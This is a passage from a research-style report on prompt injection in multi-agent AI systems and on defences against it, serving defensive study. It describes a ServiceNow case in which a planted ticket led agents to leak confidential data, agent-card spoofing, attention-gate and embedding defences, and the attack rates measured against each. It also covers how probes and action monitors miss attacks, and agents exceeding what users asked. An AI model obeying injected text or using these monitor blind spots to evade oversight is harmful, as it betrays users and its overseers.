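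In Costello's demonstration, an attacker with few permissions created a support ticket and hid a request in its description. An administrator then asked an agent to process the ticket. The agent was meant only to read and categorise tickets, but the request led it to recruit a second agent that could edit records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them.

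ServiceNow's access controls had correctly prevented the attacker from opening the confidential ticket, but they let the agents open it because the agents ran with the administrator's permissions. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to send data out by email and to give a malicious user an administrator's role.

The attack relied on Now Assist's default settings, which put agents deployed in the same place on one team and let them discover each other, often without the customer realising. ServiceNow told Costello that this behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. AppOmni advises customers to require a person's approval before an agent changes records or sends email, and to put powerful agents on separate teams from those that read untrusted text.

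AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it has an interest in publicising the problem, but customers can follow this advice using only ServiceNow's own settings. These accounts contain no evidence that a criminal used the technique. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT, lists the finding as risk research, not an incident.

### What the protocols authenticate

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard that lets agents from different companies find each other and exchange tasks, while the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data.

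A2A treats agents much like any other business software. Red Hat (2025) explains that an agent proves its identity with credentials in the header of the web request, outside the message that the other agent's model reads. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), version 1.0 also requires checking that the caller has permission for every operation. For example, an agent that requests a list of tasks should receive only those it may see. The protocol leaves the details of these permissions to each developer.

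These checks are ordinary code and can form a security boundary around the operations they cover. They establish which agent is calling and what it may request, but not who first wrote the text in the message or whether the calling agent has just read a malicious page.

Agents advertise their skills, address and login requirements in a file called an agent card. The Agentic AI Foundation describes two ways to abuse it. An attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change the address so that tasks go to the attacker. An attacker can also put a prompt injection in the card's description, which the client's model then reads. The A2A protocol has had a field for signatures since version 0.3, and a client can expose a copied card by checking its signature against a trusted key. But a valid signature doesn't prove that an agent is safe or reliable, as *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a blog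 post from the software company API7, points out.

Even an honest identity may not help if a model chooses between agents by how they describe themselves. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model 106 flight-booking requests and a set of agent cards, including two for the same kind of booking agent. When one of the two had a positive description and the other a negative one, the models chose the positive one about 98% of the time. When the descriptions were more similar, the models chose the more positive one 84% of the time. These are older models, and a developer can avoid the problem by choosing the agents in advance.

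MCP's 2025 specifications include an optional authorisation scheme for connections over the web. It is based on OAuth, a widely used standard for granting one program access to another, and lets a server check that a client has permission to use its tools. It doesn't check whether the text those tools return is safe, so a properly authorised connection can still deliver a malicious email or web page.

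In the office system, A2A could confirm that a task came from the orchestrator and that the orchestrator may use the mail agent. MCP could confirm that the mail agent may use the mail server. Both checks would pass even if the task contained the request from the venue's page. To catch that request, the harness would have to track where the contents of each message came from, as some designs for architectural isolation do.

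## Can the separation be built into the model itself?

The harness can identify the source of every token it puts into a model's input. It usually conveys the source through role tags, which sit in the same stream as an attacker's text. A more direct option is a second input that contains only a source label, such as "user" or "tool", for each token. An attacker couldn't change the label through the wording of a web page, because the harness would assign it according to where the page came from.

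Labels would also mark the role of every token. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Instructional Segment Embedding*, 2024) point out that ordinary tags mark the role with only a few tokens, and they expect that signal to fade in a long document. Researchers have since tried several ways of feeding labels into a model. The hard part is getting the model to act on the label instead of the style of the text.

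### Adding the role to each token

A model starts by converting each token into an embedding, a list of several thousand numbers. The word "send" gets the same embedding in a user's request as on a stranger's web page. Wu and colleagues add a second list of the same length, which the model learns during fine-tuning, for each of four roles (system, user, data and the model's own output):

input = token embedding + role embedding

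If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, this adds only 16,384 numbers to the model. In tests on Llama models with 8 and 13 billion parameters, role embeddings raised average resistance by up to 15.75% on a benchmark of indirect injections and by up to 18.68% on a broader benchmark that included direct injections and attempts to extract the system prompt.

Role embeddings looked less promising in the later paper *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), which compared them with special tokens plus a written explanation of the roles. Across six models, role embeddings made almost no difference to the average success rate of indirect injections, and direct injections succeeded slightly more often on three of four benchmarks. The absence of attacks in the training data doesn't obviously explain the discrepancy, since Wu and colleagues had found gains both with and without them.

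One possible reason is that the label becomes harder to detect as the model processes the input. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe could perfectly distinguish instructions from data immediately after the role embedding was added, but in later layers its accuracy fell to about what it would be in an ordinary model. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2025) proposes adding a separate role embedding at every layer to keep the label available. With this change, attacks optimised using the model's weights succeeded 1.6 to 9.2 times less often than with labels at the input only.

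### Rotating the data

Zverev and colleagues instead propose rotating the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. Their method, ASIDE, splits each embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), which has the same length but is perpendicular to the original. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to train, and the words in a document keep the same relationships to one another.

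After ordinary fine-tuning with no attacks in the data, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. Gains against direct injections were smaller, and absent on one benchmark.

Zverev and colleagues also ran a causal test, which the role-probe studies lacked. They kept the text of each injection the same but gave its tokens the embeddings of instructions instead of data. The model then carried out the injection almost twice as often. The label therefore directly affected the model's behaviour, although the model sometimes obeyed injections labelled as data.

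### A separate stream for each role

*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single sequence with parallel ones, arranged like a table with a column for each role. At each step, the model reads one new row and can write in its own columns, using everything in the earlier rows. Each column has its own position numbers and a learned embedding that identifies it. The main purpose is to let a model read, think and answer at the same time, but the layout also identifies each token's role to the model.

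Su and colleagues fine-tuned two small Qwen models in this format and compared them with copies trained on the same data in a single stream. The training data contained no attacks.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, one stream | Qwen2.5-7B, parallel streams | Qwen3-4B, one stream | Qwen3-4B, parallel streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, indirect injection | 76.0% | 42.2% | 80.7% | 41.9% |
| TensorTrust, direct injection | 75.6% | 54.8% | 74.6% | 47.1% |
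| Gandalf, extracting a secret | 97.6% | 96.2% | 98.8% | 95.7% |

These are large reductions for models with no security training, but attacks still succeeded more than 40% of the time. Parallel streams made almost no difference on Gandalf, where the attacker tries to extract a secret. Every column can use information from every other, so the streams identify sources without isolating them. Su and colleagues suggest that future work restrict some of these connections.

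### Gates on attention

The defence in *Heads of Security* controls how much a model draws on text from each source. A transformer combines information from different tokens through attention heads, and each layer contains many of them. For each token, a head scores that token and the ones before it for relevance, converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, and combines the tokens' information in those proportions. Heads specialise to some extent, and some matter more than others for following instructions.

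Shilov and colleagues give each head a set of gates. A head that helps the model follow instructions can largely ignore a web page while other heads continue to read it, so the model can still summarise the page. The method works as follows:

1. The harness assigns every token to one of three channels. System prompts, user messages and the model's own output are trusted, tool results are untrusted, and the chat template's tokens have their own channel.
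2. Each head has nine learned numbers, one for each combination of the channel doing the reading and the channel it reads from.
3. The function σ converts each number *g* into a gate between 0 and 1.
4. The head adds the logarithm of the gate to its relevance score before converting the scores into shares.

If *s*ⱼ is the original score for token *j*, and *g*ⱼ is the number for its channel, the token's share of attention is:

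aⱼ = exp(sⱼ + log σ(gⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(sₖ + log σ(gₖ))

Adding the logarithm multiplies the token's weight by the gate, because exp(*s* + log σ) equals σ × exp(*s*). Suppose a head in the mail agent splits its attention between the user's request and an instruction planted on the venue's page. The weights below are invented, and the gates come from Shilov and colleagues' illustration.

| Text | Original weight | Original share | Gate | New weight | New share |
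|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 3 | 30% | 1 | 3 | 67% |
| Planted instruction | 6 | 60% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 13% |
| Template tokens | 1 | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |

The planted instruction originally gets twice as much attention as the user's request. With the gates, it gets a fifth as much.

Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, and the method trains nine numbers per head, for a total of 46,080. The model's original 70 billion parameters stay fixed. SecAlign trains 349 million parameters on the same model. Shilov and colleagues reused SecAlign's method of training on pairs of good and bad answers, so the two approaches differ mainly in which parameters they train.

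The gates have to differ between heads. When Shilov and colleagues cut every head's attention to untrusted text in GPT-OSS-20B to about a tenth, attack success on AgentDojo fell to 1.5%, but the model completed only 50.8% of its tasks under attack. Learned gates, which differ between heads, raised task completion to 59.6% and lowered attack success to 1.1%.

A related design uses one set of adjustments for all heads and layers. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) combines this design with role embeddings and reports near-zero attack success on four sets of injections. However, its training examples labeled only the planted instruction as untrusted and treated the surrounding document as permitted content. A real harness can label a whole web page as untrusted, but it can't pick out the malicious sentence in advance.

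### How well the gates resist attack

Shilov and colleagues tested the gates with RL-Hammer, which trains one language model to attack another. The strongest attacker succeeded 10% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B with gates, compared with 85% against the SecAlign version. For Llama-3.3-70B, the rates were 1% with gates and 82% with SecAlign.

These low rates may partly reflect how hard it was to train the attacker. The most successful attacker had been trained against SecAlign. The one trained directly against the gated GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, so it had few successes to learn from. Yin and colleagues' staged training overcame a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Luna and might also do better against the gates.

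The next test was a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full access to the model's weights. An AI system refined the attack over 50 rounds to defeat the gated GPT-OSS-20B. The resulting program searched for 120 tokens to add to each injection. To reach a 50% success rate, it needed 2.6 to 3.6 times as much computation against the gated model as against the original model or SecAlign.

The attack's success rate still passed 50% within the budget. On AgentDojo, this took about 6 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per example. A current data-centre chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so the extra computation might add minutes to an attack. White-box access is a strong assumption for a closed model, but anyone can download an open one.

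One reason the gates can fail may be that a document's text can offset them. A gate of 0.1 lowers a token's score by about 2.3, so wording that raises the score by 2.3 cancels it. Ten gated tokens with the same score also have as much combined weight as one such token would have without the gate. A gate of exactly zero would prevent both, but the head could then read nothing from the document.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) proves more generally that a model can't guarantee perfect protection if trusted and untrusted text pass through the same computation without enforced separation. If the model's internal representations of the two kinds of text overlap at all, even the best possible classifier will sometimes confuse them. Hard barriers, such as separate encoders or strict limits on attention, fall outside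 the proof. The gates are adjustable weights, so they don't provide the enforced separation that a guarantee would require. The proof doesn't show how often attacks will succeed in practice.

### What the gates cost

On most standard tests, the gated models performed about as well as the originals. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, GPT-OSS-20B scored 67.2% with gates and 68.3% without them when the prompt included five worked examples. SecAlign reduced the score to 59.4%, and ASIDE reduced it to 52.1%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the gates reduced the score from 56.3% to 54.8%, while SecAlign reduced it to 16.1%.

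The SecAlign model often answered one of the examples in a prompt instead of the final question. It had similar trouble in conversations. After a question about Thai food, it ignored a request for a chocolate chip cookie recipe and began describing pad thai. When the user then asked an unrelated question, it went back to the recipe. Shilov and colleagues think that SecAlign learned habits specific to its single-turn training data, while the gates were not flexible enough to learn them. More varied training data might fix the problem.

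Results for agents were less consistent. The table shows Llama-3.3-70B's performance on three benchmarks, including WASP, which tests web agents. The attacks were fixed in advance.

| Benchmark | Measure | Original | SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tasks completed without attack | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| AgentDojo | Attack success | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDyn | Tasks completed without attack | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
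| AgentDyn | Attack success | 18.5% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| WASP | Tasks completed without attack | 66.5% | 62.7% | 62.2% |
| WASP | Attack success | 7.6% | 2.4% | 1.4% |

On AgentDyn, the gates nearly halved the number of tasks the model completed, which would be a high price for many operators.

ASIDE did much worse with agents. The version that Shilov and colleagues built for GPT-OSS-20B completed about 10% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 63% for the original model. In 79 of 95 tasks without an attack, it never successfully called a tool. In one of those, it wrote that it was fetching a to-do list and then stopped. ASIDE's inventors had designed it for single exchanges and had not tested it on agents. Three of them also worked on Heads of Security, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the poor result.

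The gates also made the model less likely to warn the user. In a test where an agent summarised emails, the original GPT-OSS-20B reported 11% of injections and the gated version reported 3%. A minority of heads had learned to attend more to untrusted text. When the researchers kept only those heads' gates, the model reported 28% of injections and still rarely obeyed them. An operator who wants to learn about attacks might therefore prefer different gates from one who only wants the model to ignore them.

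### Do the gates correct role confusion?

Shilov and colleagues also applied Ye and colleagues' role probes to GPT-OSS-20B. In the original model, the probes often failed to identify tool results as tool text. With gates, they identified tool results much more accurately and gave injected instructions lower scores as user text. This is consistent with the gates helping the model keep track of sources, but it doesn't establish that better role perception made attacks succeed less often, because the gates also directly reduce the influence of untrusted text.

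Edelman and colleagues note that published tests of role embeddings, parallel streams and gaps in position numbers did not include imitations of special tokens, which have been very effective against ordinary models. A label should help with these attacks, since an imitation marker in a web page would carry the same untrusted label as the rest of the page. But a model that also relies on markers could still be fooled. Shilov and colleagues' trained attackers could imitate markers if that helped, so they tested the gates more broadly than a fixed list of attacks would.

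### Who decides what to trust?

All these designs depend on accurate labels. The harness can label every page as untrusted for a program that summarises web pages. But a strict separation would stop a coding assistant from following installation instructions in a downloaded file. Shilov and colleagues say their method enforces a boundary but can't determine where that boundary should be or which instructions the user has authorised.

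Messages between agents are harder to label. In the office example, the web-reading agent's report mixes a legitimate request with the attacker's. If the orchestrator's harness labels the report as untrusted, the gates will discourage the orchestrator from following either request. If it labels the report as trusted, the attacker's request reaches the orchestrator with full authority.

More channels would add little overhead. Seven channels, one for each of the office system's six sources and one for the template, would need about 251,000 gates in Llama-3.3-70B. But a sentence that an agent writes after reading both the user's request and a web page has no single source. Shilov and colleagues' scheme labels everything a model writes as trusted, so an injection gains a trusted label when the model paraphrases it. Like a role tag, the label then identifies only the latest writer, not the original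 source.

The gates also need attention heads that score individual tokens. Some newer models replace part of this mechanism with linear attention, which summarises earlier text without keeping a separate score for each token. The gates would need a different design to work with linear attention.

### Does the channel have to be present from the start?

Researchers added all these designs to models after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from ordinary text. Because that text has no role labels, the model learns to infer who is speaking from style and context. Fine-tuning may leave that habit in place, for the same reason that it doesn't force models to rely on special tokens.

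On this argument, the label should be present from pretraining, so that the model learns to use it along with everything else. Later training should include examples in which the label and the style disagree, and reward the model for acting on the label. Without those examples, a model pretrained with labels might still rely on style because it is easier to use.

The fading of role embeddings supports this argument, as does Edelman and colleagues' toy model, which still relied on content after learning from genuine markers. Heads of Security is evidence against the strongest version of it. It changed behaviour considerably by adding 46,080 numbers and leaving the pretrained weights unchanged, perhaps because the gates act on attention directly and don't require the model to learn what a new signal means.

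Pretraining with labels would also be difficult. Zverev and colleagues point out that web text doesn't come with labels separating instructions from data. Developers would have to label a large amount of it, and labelling everything as data would teach the model nothing about the difference. None of these studies pretrained a model with a source channel, so they can't show whether the benefit would justify the effort. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with the channel from the start and one with it added only during fine-tuning, and then attack both with text that imitates the user.

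## What do external filters and monitors add?

A guardrail is a filter, monitor or approval step that runs outside the model, so it can still stop an attack after the model has mistaken someone else's text for the user's. In the office example, the harness could screen the venue's web page before the web-reading agent receives it, monitor that agent's activations while it processes the page, check the mail agent's tool call before running it, or ask the user to approve the email.

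### Screening the text that comes in

An input classifier scores text for signs of an injection, and the harness blocks or flags anything above a threshold. A sanitiser removes the suspicious part and passes on the rest. Both read the same text as the agent, but they have a narrower task and no tools an attacker could misuse. They fail when an injection looks like ordinary content. Many are language models, so the attacker's text can fool them too.

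*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a "structural ceiling" on how well input filters can detect subtle indirect injections. The tool it tested only matched fixed text patterns, so that result is weak evidence about stronger filters. But Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks also beat trained detectors more than 70% of the time.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested two language-model "firewalls" between an agent and its tools. The Sanitizer receives the user's task and a tool's output, and rewrites the output to remove any planted instructions. The Minimizer removes information from tool calls that the task doesn't require, so that a hijacked agent gives away less. The table shows results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo.

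| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

The Sanitizer stopped every attack with modest drawbacks, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that this is partly because the benchmarks are weak. Some of AgentDojo's injections overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent failed the task whether or not it obeyed the attacker. Another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 9% even without a defence.

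They then built a stronger test from AgentDojo's Slack tasks, trying a stronger attack only when the previous one failed. The standard attacks never beat the Sanitizer. Injections disguised as harmless metadata succeeded in 12.5% of cases, and a language model that had information about the defence and revised its attacks over ten rounds succeeded in another 17.5%. The total of 30% is much lower than the 75.5% for PromptArmor, a similar filter, but far from the "perfect security" that the paper's abstract reports on existing benchmarks.

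A newer sanitiser, *MINE* (2026), removes passages that seem irrelevant to the user's task. An attacker who knew how it worked succeeded 4.8% of the time on one set of documents and 23.2% on a longer version. Two other defences also had low attack success rates, but only because they discarded the document. With either of them in place, the system answered fewer than 10% of questions correctly on the shorter set.

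### Comparing the role a model perceives with the real one

An activation monitor reads the model's internal state, which can contain information that never appears in its output. Edelman and colleagues use such a monitor to detect role spoofing. The harness records the true role of every token, so if a probe can estimate the role the model assigns to each token, a mismatch reveals the attack.

They trained their probe as follows:

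1. A program generated artificial conversations using the model's real chat template, but filled every message with random tokens.
2. The researchers ran the model on these conversations and recorded its activations at every layer.
3. They trained a linear classifier to predict, from one token's activations, whether the token was in a tool result or in a user or assistant message.

Because the text is random, the probe can learn only from the effect of the genuine tags. When the probe is in use, it scores every token in a tool result, and the most suspicious token determines the score for the whole result. An attacker therefore can't lower the score by surrounding an injection with harmless text, as they could if the token scores were averaged.

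Edelman and colleagues compared this role probe, which was trained on random text, with probes trained to recognise injections from 400 clean and 400 injected conversations. They tested the probes on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, using new attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs. The role probe performed best, catching over 99% of the attacks with no false alarms. The probes trained on injections did worse, even though their training attacks resembled the test attacks, and they did worst when their training included no forged role markers. A probe trained on attacks may learn what those particular attacks look like, a risk the role probe avoids because it needs no examples of attacks.

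The probe raised no false alarms in about 2,150 clean test runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.14%. None of the reported attacks was designed to evade the probe, so its resistance to an adaptive attacker is unknown. The probe also needs the model's activations, so operators can normally use it only on open models.

The probe detects only role spoofing. It would miss an injection that the model correctly recognised as tool output but followed anyway, perhaps because the request seemed useful for the task. It would also miss the last step of the attack on the office system, because the orchestrator's task reaches the mail agent under a real user tag, so the perceived and true roles match.

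### Why another test of role probes found weaker results

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five ways of detecting injections from a model's internal state, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts for each of two open models. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They calculated it separately for successful and failed attacks.

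| Monitor | What it looks for | Qwen, succeeded | Qwen, failed | Gemma, succeeded | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Signs that the prompt contains an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | Concepts related to attacks | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving to untrusted text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | Untrusted text that resembles system text | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
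| Exposure probe | Signs that an agent has just read an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

The role probe's scores of 0.822 and 0.802 are fairer to compare with Edelman and colleagues' near-perfect detection than its lowest score, 0.631. The 0.631 is for attacks that failed, and a model that resisted an attack may never have confused the roles. Edelman and colleagues excluded attacks that never fooled the model.

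Several other differences could explain the remaining gap. Many of Gupta and Tembey's attacks didn't imitate a trusted role, so a role probe had less to detect. Gupta and Tembey also put the untrusted text inside a user message and measured how much it resembled system text. That may be a weak signal, because Ye and colleagues found that position affects the system role more than style does. Edelman and colleagues instead checked whether text in a tool result looked like something other than tool output.

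The probes also differed. Gupta and Tembey followed Ye and colleagues' design, training on single documents and reading one layer. They also averaged the scores of up to 16 tokens, which can dilute a short injection in a long document. Part of the gap probably comes from the probe's design, since Edelman and colleagues' probe also outperformed Ye and colleagues' design on the same attacks. However, no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

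Gupta and Tembey found that PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting attacks that failed than attacks that succeeded. A blatant injection is easy for both the monitor and the model to recognise, while a subtle one may get past both. A detector could therefore score well overall while adding little protection against the attacks that the model fails to resist. The study is limited because it used two fairly small models and adapted the five methods to a format that most of them were not designed for.

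A monitor can also change the model's activations instead of raising an alarm. *CounterSteer* (2026) does this to make a model less likely to follow injections. It cut an adaptive attacker's success rate to roughly a quarter of the rate without a defence, while prompt-based defences failed. Its remaining weakness was attacks that changed details of a legitimate tool call, such as where a payment goes.

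### Probes in Anthropic's products

Anthropic runs probes that inspect tool results and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. The Claude Opus 5 system card reports attack success rates with and without these probes. The browser tests also used a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. All figures are for models with extended reasoning on. The numbers in brackets refer to scenarios with at least one successful attack.

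| Test | Model | No added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23) | 2.09% (15) |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8) | 0.41% (11) |
| Operating a screen, 14 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7) | 5.11% (8) |
| Operating a screen, 14 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
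| Browser, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81) | 0.08% (1) |
| Browser, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

In coding, the probes stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5, but they barely helped Mythos 5. When Opus 5 was operating a screen, the probes reduced successful attacks from about 15 to about 7 in 2,800 attempts. With extended reasoning switched off, there was no improvement.

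Without safeguards, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of the 129 browser scenarios, so training alone did not produce the zero mentioned earlier. Anthropic doesn't report separate results for the probes and the classifier in this test.

The coding attacks were optimised against earlier models, so they don't test how well the probes would withstand attacks optimised against the probes themselves. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the probe leaves suspicious text in place and adds a warning to the model's input, so the protection still depends on the model heeding the warning.

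### Checking the action instead of the text

An action monitor checks a tool call before the harness runs it. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) divides these checks into fixed rules about a call's contents, limits on which tools and data an action may use, and judgments by a second model about whether the call fits the user's request.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor in which a second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or anything else the agent writes. A planted instruction on a web page therefore can't reach the monitor directly, and a hijacked agent can't use its own explanations to get an action approved. If the agent tries to upload a file of passwords, the monitor can block the upload because the user never asked for it.

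Harmless actions, such as reading files, skip the monitor. A fast filter checks all other actions and errs on the side of blocking. A slower review then reconsiders the actions the filter flags.

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 real ones | Dangerous calls missed, of 52 real ones | Data thefts missed, of 1,000 artificial ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
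| Filter and review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Most of the 52 real cases involved an agent going further than the user wanted, rather than an attack. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, a request to tidy up a code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

Leaving out tool results also prevents the monitor from tracing where a detail came from. If the user asks the office system to email a signed form to the venue and the web page supplies the attacker's address, the resulting tool call looks to the monitor like exactly what the user wanted.

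Anthropic also runs the monitor when one agent delegates work to another and when the results come back. It explains that inside a sub-agent "the orchestrator's instruction is the user message", so every task looks authorised. In the office system, the check at delegation could compare the mail agent's task with the user's original request and flag that the user never asked to send files to a stranger. The check on returning results examines what the sub-agent did, and might find nothing wrong with the web-reading agent, which only read a page and wrote a report.

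The best evidence for what action monitors add comes from tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time when OpenAI's Codex ran with full access and 5.8% when Codex reviewed actions automatically. No attack on the Claude models succeeded with Anthropic's safeguards on, but only 0.09% succeeded with them off, so the safeguards had few successful attacks to prevent. The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7 and were not adapted to any of these safeguards.

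### A hundred false alarms for each attack

Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents read 10,000 tool results a day, one of which contains an attack, and a filter flags 1% of the harmless ones. If the filter also catches every attack, it raises about 100 false alarms a day and one real one.

In general, if *a* is the share of results that contain an attack, *d* the share of attacks that the filter detects and *f* its false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is:

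P(attack | alarm) = d·a / (d·a + f·(1 − a))

Anthropic's action monitor has a lower false-alarm rate of 0.4%. If a system made 10,000 tool calls a day and one were dangerous, the monitor would block about 40 harmless calls a day and catch the dangerous one 83% of the time. That is about 48 false alarms for each dangerous call caught. The monitor's fast filter alone would block about 850 harmless calls a day. Its slower review clears most of them, but also lets more dangerous calls through.

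How much false alarms matter depends on how the system responds to them. Anthropic has the agent in Claude Code look for a safer way to continue after a block, so a false alarm usually causes one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user. If every alarm went to a person instead, they would have to pick out one attack from about a hundred harmless requests.

### Asking a person

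A person who approves actions knows what they meant to ask for, while a monitor can only infer it from their messages. But people stop paying attention when almost every request is harmless. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. They aren't necessarily being careless, since most of the requests are presumably fine. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they read something closely.

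Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers respond to permission prompts and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while an automatic monitor blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

People caught six commands that the monitor missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the automatic mode. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline during a session.

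Asking people to approve fewer actions may help them give more attention to the few that need their judgment. InfoQ (2026) reports that Claude Code's permission prompts fell by 84% after Anthropic added a sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit the agent's access to files and the network. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Can a statistical filter be a boundary?

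A harness can run a filter on every tool result and every action, which meets one of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. Like the model, the filter does not meet the others, because an attacker can influence its input and nobody can test it on every possible input. Anthropic similarly writes that classifiers and probes shape "only what the agent tends to do".

Combining filters doesn't remove this limit. Two filters that miss 30% and 17% of attacks would together miss about 5% if their failures were independent, but up to 17% if the same attacks fooled both. Anthropic gave its probes and action monitor different information so that they would fail independently, which should help. But Gupta and Tembey's results suggest that some detectors tend to fail on the same attacks as the model they protect.

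Lowering the odds of a successful attack is still useful. If attempts were independent and succeeded at the rates measured for Opus 5 in coding, an attacker would need about 124 tries without probes, or 385 with them, for an even chance of at least one success. But the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios, so probes may stop an attacker completely on one task and hardly slow them down on another, and an operator can't know in advance which tasks those will be.

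## How does architectural isolation work, and what does it guarantee?

Architectural isolation uses ordinary code to limit what a hijacked model can do. Unlike filters and monitors, which are meant to catch attacks, it is designed on the assumption that an attack has already worked and the model will follow any planted instructions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the strict principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action.

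An operator can partly isolate an agent by taking away tools, and isolate it further by tracking where every piece of text came from. Stronger designs take more work to build, and most reduce the number of tasks the agent can complete.

### Sandboxes and permissions

A coding agent in a sandbox with no network connection can't upload the user's passwords, whatever it has read, because the operating system blocks the attempt. Scoped permissions limit tool use in the same way, because the harness gives each agent only the tools its job requires and can restrict how the agent uses them. *From Models to Services* (2026), an overview of security for AI models offered as online services, describes an example of each. IsolateGPT runs every third-party app in its own environment, with a central hub between them, and Progent checks each tool call against detailed rules.

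In the office example, the harness could let the mail agent write only to addresses in the company's directory. That rule alone would keep the user's files from reaching the outside address. But it would also stop the user from emailing the venue, because a permission set in advance can't reflect what today's task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may get an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

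A little evidence suggests that such rules hold up when the attacker adapts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) repeats and extends Progent's own adaptive test on an open-weight model. The attack success rate was 4.2% before the attacker adapted and 2.6% after. The test was small, and the adaptive attack was probably not very strong, since it did worse than the fixed one.

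### Rules for combining powers

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three features of an agent that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The third is easy to overlook, because even an agent that can only display images from the web can leak data by putting it in an image's address. Willison advises people who connect tools themselves to avoid the combination entirely.

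Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person must supervise the agent or some other reliable check must be in place. The third property makes the rule broader than Willison's, because it also covers an attacker who wants to delete records rather than steal them.

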